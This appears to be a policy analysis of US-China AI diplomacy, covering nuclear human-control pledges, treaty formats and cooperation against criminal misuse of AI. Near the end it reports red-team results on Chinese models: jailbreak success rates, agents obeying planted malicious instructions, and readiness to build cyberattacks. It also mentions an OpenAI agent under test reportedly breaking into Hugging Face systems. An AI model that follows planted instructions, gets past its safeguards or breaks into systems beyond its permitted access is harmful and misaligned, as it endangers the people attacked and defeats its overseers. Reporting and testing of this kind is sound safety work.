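| Case | Lima sentence | Bessent's first version | Bessent's third version | Xi's words in Shenzhen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system fires nuclear missiles on its own after an attack kills the country's leaders | Breaks it | Breaks it | Breaks it | Probably breaks it |
| A president approves a nuclear launch that an AI system recommended | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it | Probably keeps it |
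| Drones choose their own targets in an offensive that a general ordered | Outside its scope | Breaks it, unless the general's order counts as involvement | Keeps it | Unclear |
| A ship's gun fires automatically at an incoming missile | Outside its scope | Breaks it, unless switching the gun on counts as involvement | Keeps it | Keeps it if the crew can switch the gun off |

All four wordings rule out the first case, which, as far as anyone knows, neither government was planning. They all seem to permit the second, which is a more realistic way for AI to contribute to a nuclear war.

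None of this creates a legal duty, because the presidents signed nothing. Both governments are politically committed to the Lima pledge, since both published it, but it is less clear that the pledge still guides American policy. When a reporter asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry it out, he answered "No, obviously not." Chinese state television, at least, was still repeating the pledge in October 2026, in CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026).

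The Shenzhen understanding is easier to hold against Washington than against Beijing. If Chinese drones started a major attack without human involvement, Washington could quote Bessent, but Beijing could answer that it had never published those words. Beijing could quote the same interview against Washington with more effect, because Bessent was speaking for his own government. His first version also seems stricter than existing American policy. As Qi summarises it, the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", along with senior review of certain weapons before development and again before fielding. "Appropriate" leaves room for a weapon that picks some targets alone, which Bessent's "always" rules out.

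### Two older nuclear pledges

China has pledged no first use of nuclear weapons since its first nuclear test in 1964, and has spent three decades trying to get other states to join. According to the white paper, it sent the other four recognised nuclear-weapon states a draft treaty on mutual no-first-use in January 1994. Russia agreed that year to a joint declaration that neither country would use nuclear weapons first against the other or aim strategic ones at it. The United States agreed only to non-targeting. In June 1998 Washington and Beijing declared that they would not target their nuclear weapons at each other, and in May 2000 all five states said their weapons were not aimed at any country. In July 2024 China was still asking for the no-first-use treaty, or at least a political statement.

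The standard objection to such pledges is that a government can reverse them in minutes and nobody can check them. This objection applies most strongly to the 1998 agreement. A missile's target is data in a computer, so a crew can change it quickly, and satellite photographs can't show the change. The agreement would still have a modest safety benefit if crews did remove the target data, because a missile launched by accident would be less likely to hit a city.

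China's leaders could also drop no-first-use with a single order, but outsiders can look for some evidence of that pledge in China's forces. A country that expects to strike second needs missiles that can survive an attack, and it has less need to fire quickly. China's submarines and mobile launchers fit this description. Its other plans are harder to interpret. The white paper lists early warning and "rapid response" among the capabilities China is improving, and these could allow it to fire after detecting an attack but before the first warhead lands. Beijing could say that this would still be second use, but an American planner would worry that a false alarm could trigger a launch.

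The human-control pledge is more like the 1998 agreement than like no-first-use. Moving an AI system from advising on a launch to ordering one might require little more than changing its software and permissions, and the missiles, submarines and bunkers would look the same from above.

### How much a pledge should change anyone's mind

Probability theory offers a way to put a number on this. Call a state sincere if it really means to keep humans in control, and insincere if it does not. A rival that hears the pledge should update its belief like this:

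odds of sincerity after the pledge = odds before × (chance that a sincere state makes the pledge ÷ chance that an insincere state makes it)

The following figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured these probabilities for China or the United States. Suppose the rival starts with even odds that the state is sincere. If 95% of sincere states would make the pledge, and 85% of insincere states would too because it requires no sacrifice, then the pledge multiplies those odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.12. This raises the probability of sincerity only from 50% to about 53%.

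Now suppose that a state would lose a lot by making the pledge falsely, so that 80% of sincere states make it but only 20% of insincere ones do. Sincere states are then four times as likely to make the pledge, so seeing it raises the rival's belief that the state is sincere from 50% to 80%.

By the same arithmetic, refusing an easy pledge can be more informative than making it. In the first example, 5% of sincere states and 15% of insincere ones stay silent, so silence lowers the rival's belief that a state is sincere from 50% to 25%. This may be why governments sign vague statements that they consider pointless. Beijing's silence on Bessent's version is also worth noticing for this reason, though leaving a claim out of a press account is weaker evidence than refusing to make it.

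Repeating a pledge adds little information. A state that bluffed in September will almost certainly bluff again in November, so the likelihood ratio for the second statement is close to 1. The starting belief also matters. If an American official was already 95% sure in 2024 that China would keep humans in charge of nuclear launches, as Sullivan's remark about imminent risk suggests he might have been, the pledge would have raised that only to about 95.5%. In Lima, both countries pledged to give up something that neither seemed to want, which made the pledge easy to agree on and not very informative.

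### Making the pledge harder to fake

Political scientists use the term "costly signal" for a step that an insincere state would find hard to take. For human control, the most likely signals of this kind are a domestic law, a military doctrine, named responsible officials and a published procedure.

A law would be a more credible pledge from Washington than from Beijing. Congress could make it a crime to connect an AI system to the equipment that sends a nuclear launch order. A president who wanted to break the pledge would then have to change the law in public or tell officers to commit a crime, and some of them would probably go to Congress or the press. China's legislature could pass the same text, but the Communist Party leads both the legislature and the armed forces, and no independent court would hear a complaint. Beijing could therefore learn more from a US law than Washington could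 from an identical Chinese one. A Chinese law would still have some value because weapons engineers and officers would have to work under it.

Doctrine is hard to fake because a military has to teach it to thousands of people and would struggle to keep a second, secret doctrine alongside it. Directive 3000.09 gives the United States a starting point, but a defence secretary can have a directive rewritten without asking Congress. The current secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a strategy memorandum early in 2026 that calls for an "AI-first" way of fighting, according to CCTV News. China's position paper on military AI, which Qi describes, is an appeal to all countries and contains no instructions for Chinese units.

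According to the white paper, command of China's nuclear forces is highly centralised, and units must exactly follow the orders of the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces. This rule requires obedience but doesn't specify how the commission gets its information. But leaders who guard their personal authority this closely have their own reasons not to hand the decision to use nuclear weapons to software. Those reasons are arguably better evidence of sincerity than the pledge.

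Naming officials is less promising. Neither government's Lima text identifies the human who would control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each could name the office that gives the order and the people who take over if its holder dies, so that a false statement could be traced to a particular person. But an American official might have to repeat the statement to Congress under oath, while a Chinese official would answer mainly to superiors who already knew the truth. The list would also help an enemy target the people on it. Yuan mentions the American and Israeli strikes that devastated Iran's top leadership in the first hours of operations. After those strikes, governments are unlikely to publish their order of succession for nuclear launches, and naming only the top office would give a rival no new information.

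A published procedure would address the weakest part of the Lima sentence, which is what happens before the decision. CCTV News retells a CNN report from September 2026 about an American patrol on the high seas. An intelligence analyst's chatbot misidentified a merchant ship's cargo, and the military, believing the ship was carrying nuclear material, began preparing to board it. Just before the operation, an officer rechecked the intelligence and discovered that the analyst had produced the report with AI. Chinese state television has an obvious interest in the story, but the details it gives come from CNN's reporter.

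Humans were involved at every stage of that incident. An analyst wrote the report, and officers planned the boarding. If they had gone ahead, they would have complied with all three of Bessent's versions. A second look at the evidence prevented the mistake. A useful procedure might therefore require analysts to label intelligence that AI helped to produce, and require somebody to compare it with a source that the AI had not processed. Governments could publish such a rule without naming their sensors, since naming them would show an enemy which second source it also had to deceive.

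These additions deter some honest governments as well, which is why the sincere state in the second example makes its pledge only 80% of the time. A secretive but sincere government might refuse more often. Suppose 40% of sincere states and 10% of insincere ones would publish a procedure. Sincere states are still four times as likely to publish, so publication still raises belief that a state is sincere from 50% to 80%. But a refusal now lowers it only to 40%, because most sincere states refuse too. China has long been secretive about its forces, so Washington should welcome a published procedure from Beijing but not read too much into a refusal.

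### Effects inside governments

These calculations count only the information a pledge gives the rival. Defenders of declarations reply that pledges also have effects at home, whether or not the rival believes them. Once a president has promised human control, a procurement office has a reason to reject a contractor's proposal for an automatic launch system, and an officer who objects to one can cite the promise. Ministries that seldom talk to each other also get a common position to follow.

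Pledges can also set norms, or shared expectations about how states behave. Qi regards Lima as a political foundation for later work on risk, and argues that Washington and Beijing should jointly support principles for AI weapons even if these lack "complete operational benchmarks". The non-targeting pledge gives this some support, since it began between two countries in 1994 and included five by 2000. But it became no more specific as it expanded, and the Lima pledge has hardly developed at all. Nobody can say whether the Lima pledge has stopped either military from automating anything, because there is no sign that either was about to automate the decision it covers.

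A pledge can only coordinate people if they read the same version of it. A Chinese officer who follows Xinhua and an American officer who follows Bessent would come away from Shenzhen with different rules. If Washington believes that China accepted Bessent's version and then sees a Chinese weapon act alone, it will conclude that Beijing broke its word, while Beijing will think it made no such promise. Xi told Biden in Lima that a country that says one thing and does another undermines trust.

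The easiest improvement would be a single text that Trump and Xi could publish in both languages when they meet in Miami in mid-December. It might say that no AI system may order a nuclear launch or transmit the order, and that a person must check any AI-generated warning of attack against a source the AI did not process. Neither commitment would reveal how good either country's AI is. Beijing has already accepted most of the first. The second involves nuclear operations, which Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua considers too sensitive for mutual transparency in the near term, so each government might first have to announce it as a rule for its own forces.

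## Multilateral or bilateral agreements

A joint text published in Miami would cover two of the nine states that have nuclear weapons. Washington could instead take the same promise to a larger group, and there are reasons to expect Beijing to prefer that. Chinese officials call the United Nations the proper place to make AI rules. Every state has one vote in the UN General Assembly, regardless of its AI capabilities. Developing countries are a majority there, and China likes to lead them. A wide agreement would also give observers less reason than a bilateral one to compare China with a stronger rival. An American drafter who accepted all of this would make every proposal multilateral rather than bilateral.

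### What China backs

Xi proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023. In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, he said China had since persuaded the UN General Assembly to adopt by consensus a resolution on AI capacity-building (helping poorer countries acquire AI skills and systems) and had founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, or WAICO (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). Premier Li Qiang had suggested such a body a year earlier (CGTN, *Chinese Premier Li Qiang calls on countries to coordinate AI governance*, 2025). Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 (Shanghai government, *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, 2026), including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Brazil (bne IntelliNews, *Xi positions China to challenge US grip on global AI rules*, 2026). WAICO's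 headquarters are in Shanghai.

Xi's new promises in that speech were all about development. He offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, AI centres run with six regional groupings such as the African Union, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. On safety, he called for early-warning and emergency-response systems and for AI to stay under human control, but announced no new Chinese commitment. *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026) describes the speech as AI diplomacy meant to challenge American dominance.

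The 2025 white paper contains the same mixture. In its chapter on emerging fields, China's State Council Information Office asks for a "pivotal role" for the UN and more say for developing countries, and argues that rules written by "certain country blocs" cannot replace universal ones. It supports a governance mechanism for military AI that all countries can join. It also objects to "overextending the concept of national security" and calls for an end to deliberate barriers to technology, a complaint about export controls.

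China has also taken this complaint to the UN, where it has submitted a resolution on the peaceful uses of technology four times since 2021. According to Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026), a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said the latest version urges states to avoid restrictions that conflict with their international obligations. CGTN's *중국 제출 결의안, 유엔총회서 또다시 압도적 찬성 통과* (2026) reported on 4 December that the full General Assembly had adopted it by a large majority. The UN lets China win votes on export controls, which it could only protest in Geneva in 2024.

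### What China has declined

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), but China's support for them didn't last. According to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, China and the United States both endorsed the "Call to Action" from The Hague in 2023. The United States also endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" from Seoul in 2024, but China did not. Neither endorsed "Pathways to Action" from A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Of the 85 states that attended in Spain, 35 signed at first. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45, including nuclear-armed Britain, France and Pakistan.

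China's delegate in Spain, Li Chijiang of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, said China would "maintain policy transparency" as it developed military AI, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. This position is close to the nuclear doctrine, so it seems more reasonable to apply that doctrine to AI, at least military AI.

Geopolitechs also summarises an explanation by Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily, who thinks Beijing found "responsible use" too vague and feared that the text would lock in the lead of the countries that developed military AI first. In Jin's account, China is catching up quickly and wants room to keep developing, and both powers doubted whether anyone could verify such rules. This is a journalist's reading and not a ministry's, but it matters for drafting. The text, which RSIS describes as covering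 legal compliance, structured testing and human responsibility, did not call for capability figures, so leaving them out isn't enough to get China's signature.

The United States also published its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China has not. Joining would have meant accepting rules that Washington wrote, something Cai Cuihong of Fudan University says China would refuse to do.

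China abstained in December 2025 when the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, on AI in the command systems of nuclear weapons, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The resolution demanded that states keep "human control and oversight" over these systems, in the wording reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), and urged nuclear-armed states to publish national policies affirming the principle. This abstention is harder to explain, because the resolution asked for transparency of intentions in the forum Beijing prefers.

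According to a separate RSIS analysis, the United States, Britain and France said they voted against the text because it ignored the possible benefits of AI in nuclear command. Russia also voted against it, arguing that the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first. RSIS describes China's reasoning as similar to theirs.

The resolution was also much broader than the Lima sentence, because it covered the whole command system and not just the decision to launch.

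| Text | Setting | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM "Call to Action", 2023 | Summit of invited states | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| US Political Declaration, 2023 | Text written by Washington | Did not endorse | Wrote it |
| REAIM "Blueprint for Action", 2024 | Summit of invited states | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| Lima sentence, 2024 | Bilateral | Affirmed | Affirmed |
| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | UN General Assembly | Abstained | Voted against |
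| REAIM "Pathways to Action", 2026 | Summit of invited states | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Incident channel, 2026 | Bilateral | Agreed | Agreed |

Of these texts, China agreed to both bilateral ones and one of the five multilateral ones. This comparison overstates the success of bilateral talks because UN votes are recorded whatever the result, while governments seldom publish bilateral texts they failed to agree on. The bilateral texts were also short and undemanding.

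### How much of the argument survives

China's preference for the UN seems genuine. The Netherlands and South Korea also sponsor a General Assembly resolution on military AI, which covers many of the same issues as their summits. In November 2025, 166 states voted for its latest version in committee and five voted against, according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025). China did not vote against it, although it had refused the same sponsors' Seoul text a year earlier. But China is flexible about what counts as multilateral. WAICO is separate from the UN, and its 29 founders are fewer than a sixth of the UN's members, though China can point out that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing.

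Formal equality among states suits China on export controls, where most states are on its side, but less so on nuclear weapons, where 118 states that have none can make demands of the nine that do. A bilateral text offers Beijing a different kind of equality, as the only government that Washington treats as a peer on AI. Some Chinese analysts value this status. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank, argued in May 2026 that only China and the United States have the resources and convening power to move the world towards effective AI governance, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

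China does lead developing countries, but mostly on issues other than risk. Those countries want training, equipment and a voice in making rules, and China offers them all three. An American who brought a proposal on loss of control to this group would probably have to negotiate over technology transfer as well. The group isn't always united. In November 2026 a UN committee voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, to approve a Russian draft on the civilian governance of AI, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft also dealt with the UN's international scientific panel on AI and its global dialogue on AI governance. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to attend the next round of the dialogue. Mexico voted yes but asked states to respect the Assembly's existing mandates for both bodies. China did not co-sponsor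 the draft, but according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua did.

The claim about pairing is the weakest part. Suppose 60 states agree to report every AI model that their companies train with more than a certain amount of computation. Fifty-six of them have nothing to report. The published list has 21 American models, 13 Chinese ones, and one each from France and Canada. The list in effect compares China with the United States, and 58 other governments can read it. A bilateral promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches involves no such comparison. Whether an agreement exposes the capability gap depends on the information it requires, and adding signatories without frontier models does not hide the gap.

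A large forum does make it easier to refuse a proposal. China was one of 44 states that abstained on resolution 80/23, along with India and Pakistan, and its abstention attracted little notice. In bilateral talks, China would be the only country refusing.

### The American objection

The United States used to be more supportive of AI resolutions at the UN. Before the General Assembly adopted its first one in March 2024, Biden's national security adviser said it would be a "historic step forward", according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). The United States also voted for the military AI resolution that year, but in 2025 it voted against the new version, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. Its delegation said the new resolution could be a step towards "creating a global governance regime designed to institute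 centralized control over a critical technology", as Klare reports.

The American statement is hard to defend as a description of the resolution, which did little more than ask states to work on the risks and arrange a three-day meeting about them. It is more reasonable as a prediction of where such meetings lead, since Xi said in Shanghai that he wanted a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date". Klare connects the vote with Trump's talk of a race for global dominance in AI, which suggests that the administration would dislike the resolution even if the UN had no plans to control anything.

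Washington kept to this position in November 2026, when it complained that the Russian draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. By then it was less isolated. Britain said the vote showed a lack of consensus, and the European Union complained that the draft would influence a separate UN digital policy process before substantive talks began. But these allies objected to the procedure, and they still take part in UN work on AI.

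Neither power has joined the middle-sized countries either. In September 2026, 21 countries called for tougher oversight of frontier models (The Hague Insider, *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI*, 2026). Their statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), cites AI systems that have got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. For now, bilateral talks are the only setting where both governments have recently agreed to anything on AI risk.

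### What each format costs

Larger groups of governments produce weaker texts. Suppose that each government has a 98% chance of accepting a certain sentence, and that governments decide independently. The chance that all of them accept it is about 96% for two governments, 56% for 29, and 2% for all 193 UN members. For even odds with 193 members, each government would have to be 99.6% likely to accept the sentence, and drafters usually achieve this by removing anything that might bother anybody. Governments often decide in blocs, so the true odds are better, but they still fall as the group grows.

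"Pathways to Action" is a discouraging example because its drafters diluted it, yet it received fewer endorsements than either earlier text. RSIS found that it left out three of the five main recommendations made by the REAIM process's expert commission, including a legally binding agreement on human control over nuclear use and a permanent forum for dialogue. Some governments hesitated for reasons unrelated to AI. Delegates said that tension between the United States and its European allies made some countries reluctant to sign joint agreements, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026).

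The General Assembly can avoid diluting a text by putting it to a vote, since adoption needs only a majority. But then the states that matter most can vote no and carry on, as the nuclear powers did with resolution 80/23.

Large groups also negotiate slowly, while AI models change a good deal in six months. China and Russia submitted a draft treaty against weapons in space in 2008 and updated it in 2014, and the white paper was still calling for negotiations in 2025.

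Bilateral talks are quicker, but they reveal more about each side, even if neither shares any figures. After a day comparing test procedures, American engineers would have a fair idea of how experienced their Chinese counterparts were. Bilateral arrangements also depend on one relationship, so a dispute over tariffs or Taiwan can stop them. The two governments may also publish conflicting accounts of what they agreed, as Washington and Beijing did after Shenzhen. A UN General Assembly resolution, by contrast, has one official text in six languages, including Chinese and English.

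### A bilateral text that other states can join

Sun Chenghao's plan for the Lima sentence combines the two formats. The pledge would spread "horizontally" to other nuclear powers and the UN, and "vertically" as the two governments added operational detail. Sun doesn't say how other states would join, but a short text could settle that:

- Each state that publishes this statement will keep a human being in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.
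- Any state may join by publishing the statement in its own name.
- A state's refusal or withdrawal does not change what the others have promised.

Washington and Beijing would publish the text together, with one agreed version in each language. Nobody else could reopen the wording, so it would stay as strong or as weak as the two governments had made it. Its last line would stop Russia from holding up the rest by staying out.

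Britain, France and Russia could join next, through the regular talks among the five recognised nuclear powers. China likes this forum, having revived the talks in 2019 and led work on two editions of a shared glossary of nuclear terms. In January 2022 the five leaders declared there that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had first agreed on in 1985. The non-targeting pledges of the 1990s spread from bilateral agreements to all five powers in much the same way.

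This sequence would also meet some of the objections to resolution 80/23. The nuclear powers would talk first, as Russia wanted. The three Western powers wanted room for AI's benefits in nuclear command, and a promise about only the decision to launch would leave plenty, though partly because it omits sensors and warning systems.

Including India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea is more awkward. Inviting them to join a list of nuclear powers might look like recognition of their arsenals, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty withholds. Israel has never said publicly that it has nuclear weapons, so it could hardly sign as a nuclear state. Letting any state join avoids both problems, because nobody has to issue an invitation and states without nuclear weapons, such as Japan or Brazil, could make the same promise.

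Each of Sun's two directions makes the other harder. If the two governments add detail before opening the text, fewer states will join. If they open it first, they will have to consult every new member about the detail. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which covers weapons such as mines and incendiaries, handles this with a general agreement and separate protocols that states can choose among. China has joined the convention and all five protocols. Here, the launch pledge could be the general agreement, and a rule about checking AI-generated warnings could be a protocol that the five powers, or only two of them, accept later.

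The multilateral route would suit the incident channel less well, because each additional government that receives a warning learns what went wrong and could leak it.

Non-nuclear states might call the arrangement a private deal between two powers. Cai has warned against letting AI governance become a "closed club", and the 118 states that voted for resolution 80/23 would notice that the new text demanded less and left out the resolution's references to disarmament. The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), opens by reaffirming that eliminating nuclear weapons is the only absolute guarantee against their use.

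Taking the pledge to the UN would probably be the hardest step for Washington, which has voted against much milder resolutions. China could introduce a resolution that welcomed the pledge without adding to it, and the United States could abstain. This would give Beijing its UN endorsement, and the American pledge would stay the same whether or not the resolution passed.

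## Commitments against misuse by non-state actors

Bessent has presented the AI talks as a way for governments to restrain other people, whereas a pledge about nuclear launches restrains the governments that make it. According to MacCarthy and Schonander's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), he wanted a "protocol" for keeping powerful models from non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminal gangs.

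The argument for starting there has three steps:

1. Both governments fear terrorists and criminals who use AI.
2. A duty to stop such people does not require either government to describe its own military power.
3. Misuse by non-state actors is therefore the easiest subject to agree on.

Experts from both countries make this case. Xiao sees non-state misuse as the clearest opening and thinks the obstacles are more political than technical, since specialists already discuss these problems unofficially. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* makes the case most fully, in essays by members of the Track II dialogue that Brookings runs with Xiao's centre. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, argues there that the two countries make the vast majority of the world's top models and that both are targets. Zheng Lefeng, a Chinese participant, writes that the aim is to keep the most dangerous capabilities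 from third parties, not to constrain either country's AI development. In Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, an interview from before the Beijing summit, Chan says such work "does not require broad trust".

The closest thing to official Chinese support for such commitments is Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), from the Shanghai meeting where Xi spoke in July. The chair calls for joint action against the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and transnational organised crime. The chair also wants leading AI companies to put guardrails on their models, because frontier AI threatens finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport. The chair does not ask for test scores or computing figures. However, the statement is a host's summary, so it commits the Chinese government to very little.

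### What the two governments could do

Screening DNA orders is the measure that involves either country's AI the least. A screening rule would require companies that make DNA to compare each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings recommends screening people who seek advanced synthesis tools. If a cult learned from an AI model how to rebuild a virus and only American firms screened orders, the cult would order from China, so each country's screening protects the other. O'Hanlon warns that biological work is hard to verify because laboratories lack the large, distinctive footprint of nuclear sites. But a government could partly check a screening promise by having someone place a suspicious order abroad and seeing whether it arrives.

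Customer checks apply the same idea to AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models with the strongest hacking skills, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In August 2026, the Beijing company Z.ai held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks while vetted security partners tested it, then released them to everybody. Z.ai said it waited because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

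Beijing may regard American customer checks as export controls run by companies. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to its Claude Mythos model to fix their software, but included no Chinese institutions and turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access. Chinese banks therefore lack the best new defences against the new attacks they face.

Chan also wants the two governments to warn each other about criminals' methods, including sample prompts and model outputs, patterns of behaviour and likely aims. Warnings about ongoing incidents would go through the incident channel. If Chinese police found a gang using a chatbot to impersonate bank staff, American companies could adjust their filters before the gang reached American customers. Chan would add non-binding guidelines on what models should refuse, to prevent "safety arbitrage", in which attackers look for the least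 restrictive model in either country.

Xiao's two lists, one of protected infrastructure and one of unacceptable cyber activities, look less promising because ransomware gangs will ignore them. If the lists apply only to criminals, they cover acts that are already crimes. If they also apply to the governments' own hackers, they could prevent attacks on power grids, but they would also limit military and intelligence work, which starting with non-state actors was meant to avoid.

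Xiao proposes fighting fraud by making the two countries' provenance marks compatible. These are labels or hidden watermarks showing that AI made a picture, voice or video. A bank in Ohio could then detect a cloned voice that a criminal had made with a Chinese app. China would bring more experience than the United States because its regulators have built an end-to-end labelling system, according to Sheehan (2026) in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. The marks would help catch only careless criminals, because someone running an open-weight model on a private computer can usually leave them out.

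### Do the two governments fear the same people?

The United States and China both have reason to worry about criminals using AI. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports growing fears in autumn 2026 that more autonomous models would greatly increase hacking. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judge that the weak safeguards of Z.ai's model significantly increase the hacking capabilities available to malicious actors, although these capabilities also help defenders.

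A model that anyone can download puts both countries at risk, but state hackers can download it too, and many Americans think the Chinese state is the larger threat. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that the most significant risks of Chinese AI come from the political system behind it, including its cyber operations and espionage. An agreement about terrorists would not reduce those risks. It could still be worth having, since an agreement on DNA orders does not make Chinese espionage easier. The case against sharing warnings is stronger. If an American company sends Beijing the prompts a hacking group used, and the group turns out to work for Chinese intelligence, Beijing learns which of its operations the Americans have noticed.

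The governments also disagree about who the bad actors are. In 2020 the United States dropped the East Turkistan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur group, from one of its terrorism lists, while Beijing still calls it a terrorist organisation. The Shanghai statement's term "extremist" is even vaguer. Xiao's proposal for coordinated responses to AI-generated disinformation has the same problem, because China's early AI rules were meant to protect its controls on information, and Sheehan notes that parts of the Chinese approach conflict with American values on free speech. Drafters could avoid much of this disagreement by listing specific acts, such as ordering pathogen DNA or holding a hospital's records to ransom, instead of using words like "terrorist".

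### Part-time state hackers and unattributed attacks

A non-state actor is a person or group not acting under a state's lawful authority, but some people fit that description only part of the time. A hacker might break into foreign ministries for a Chinese intelligence service during the week and use the same tools to extort money from hospitals at the weekend. If Washington sent Beijing the hacker's name, Beijing could arrest a useful employee, refuse and so hint at the connection, or reply that it cannot find the person. It would probably choose the last, because it would lose nothing and Washington could hardly disprove the claim. Beijing would have the same trouble if it asked Washington about a hacker who worked for an American contractor. In the Brookings collection, Qi Haotian points out that state and non-state domains overlap, since companies, researchers and individual developers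 often belong partly to both.

Defining the duty by the act would also help a little. If both governments promised to prosecute anyone who extorts money from a hospital, a government that wanted to protect its hacker would have to break the promise or say the extortion was official business.

Attribution, or working out who carried out an attack, is a harder problem. Intruders usually pass through other people's computers in several countries, so the last address in the trail is little help in locating them. Investigators have often compared an attacker's code with code from earlier attacks, but Chan describes AI agents that write custom code during an intrusion, which would leave less to compare. If the attacker uses a hosted model, the company that runs it may have records of the requests, but an attacker who downloads an open-weight model leaves no such records.

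Governments may also stay silent when they know who is responsible. Suppose an intrusion stops payments at a Chicago bank, and investigators can trace it only as far as rented servers in Shanghai. American intelligence believes a Chinese contractor did it, but the evidence is an intercepted call, and publishing it would end the interception. Beijing says criminals rented the servers. Neither government names a culprit, so nobody can tell whether a promise about non-state actors applies. The culprit could also be a third party who chose Shanghai to implicate China, which Chan calls spoofing.

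Each government could promise to cut off, within 24 hours of receiving technical evidence, any server on its territory that is attacking a hospital, bank or power grid. Because the duty would depend on the server's location, the two sides would not have to agree on who was using it. An American request would contain addresses and times, and any intercepted communications could stay secret. A government that had ordered the attack could still delay until the damage was done, and a dishonest one could ask its rival to shut down machines that were not involved in any attack. But over many requests, each side would learn how quickly the other acts, which is better evidence than a denial.

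### Open-weight models misused abroad

Suppose a gang in one country downloads a Chinese open-weight model, runs it on servers in a second country and attacks a hospital in a third. The developer has no record of the gang's requests and cannot switch the model off. Neither China nor the United States would have broken a promise to prevent misuse on its own territory. To cover this case, a commitment would have to bind developers before release, which in practice would mostly mean Chinese developers.

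MacCarthy and Schonander say that almost all Chinese models are open and expect Beijing to see pressure on open models as an indirect attempt to hold back its AI industry. They recommend keeping open-source policy out of the talks and discussing only how to make open models safer. Washington would find it awkward to ask China for restrictions, because it does not restrict American open models and its 2025 AI Action Plan encourages them. The Shanghai chair's statement also praises open source a few paragraphs before it condemns misuse.

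Chinese writers also argue that open models improve security. Wei (2026), in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, denies that closed models are inherently safer. In the incident Wei discusses, according to Xiao, an OpenAI agent under test reportedly got into systems at Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, and an open Z.ai model helped contain it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), however, warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Both can be right about a given model, but a company can withdraw a model it has misjudged only if the model is hosted rather than open.

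Beijing has its own reasons to reconsider its approach to open-weight models. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) describes a government weighing security risks against its innovation strategy, and reports that policy analysts think a regulatory shift may be close. A rule that China adopts for its own reasons would probably achieve more than an American request.

### How readily Chinese models help attackers

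Most of the public evidence comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its methods matter to negotiators as much as its results.

| Model and date of results | Tester | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528, September 2025 | CAISI | Openly malicious requests, with a common jailbreak | Answered 94%, against 8% for US models |
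| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | CAISI | 30 malicious cyber requests, with and without jailbreaks | Refused most |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | CAISI | 10 tasks of building a working attack on a known flaw | Refused none |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | Attack-building tasks and a simulated company network | Safeguards did not stop it from trying |
| GLM-5.3, September 2026 | Anthropic | Simple techniques for getting past safeguards | Worked 64% to 100% of the time |

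A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a model to ignore its safety training. NIST also found that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than US frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, the testers ran DeepSeek's weights on their own machines, so the results don't reflect any extra filters DeepSeek might use in its own service.

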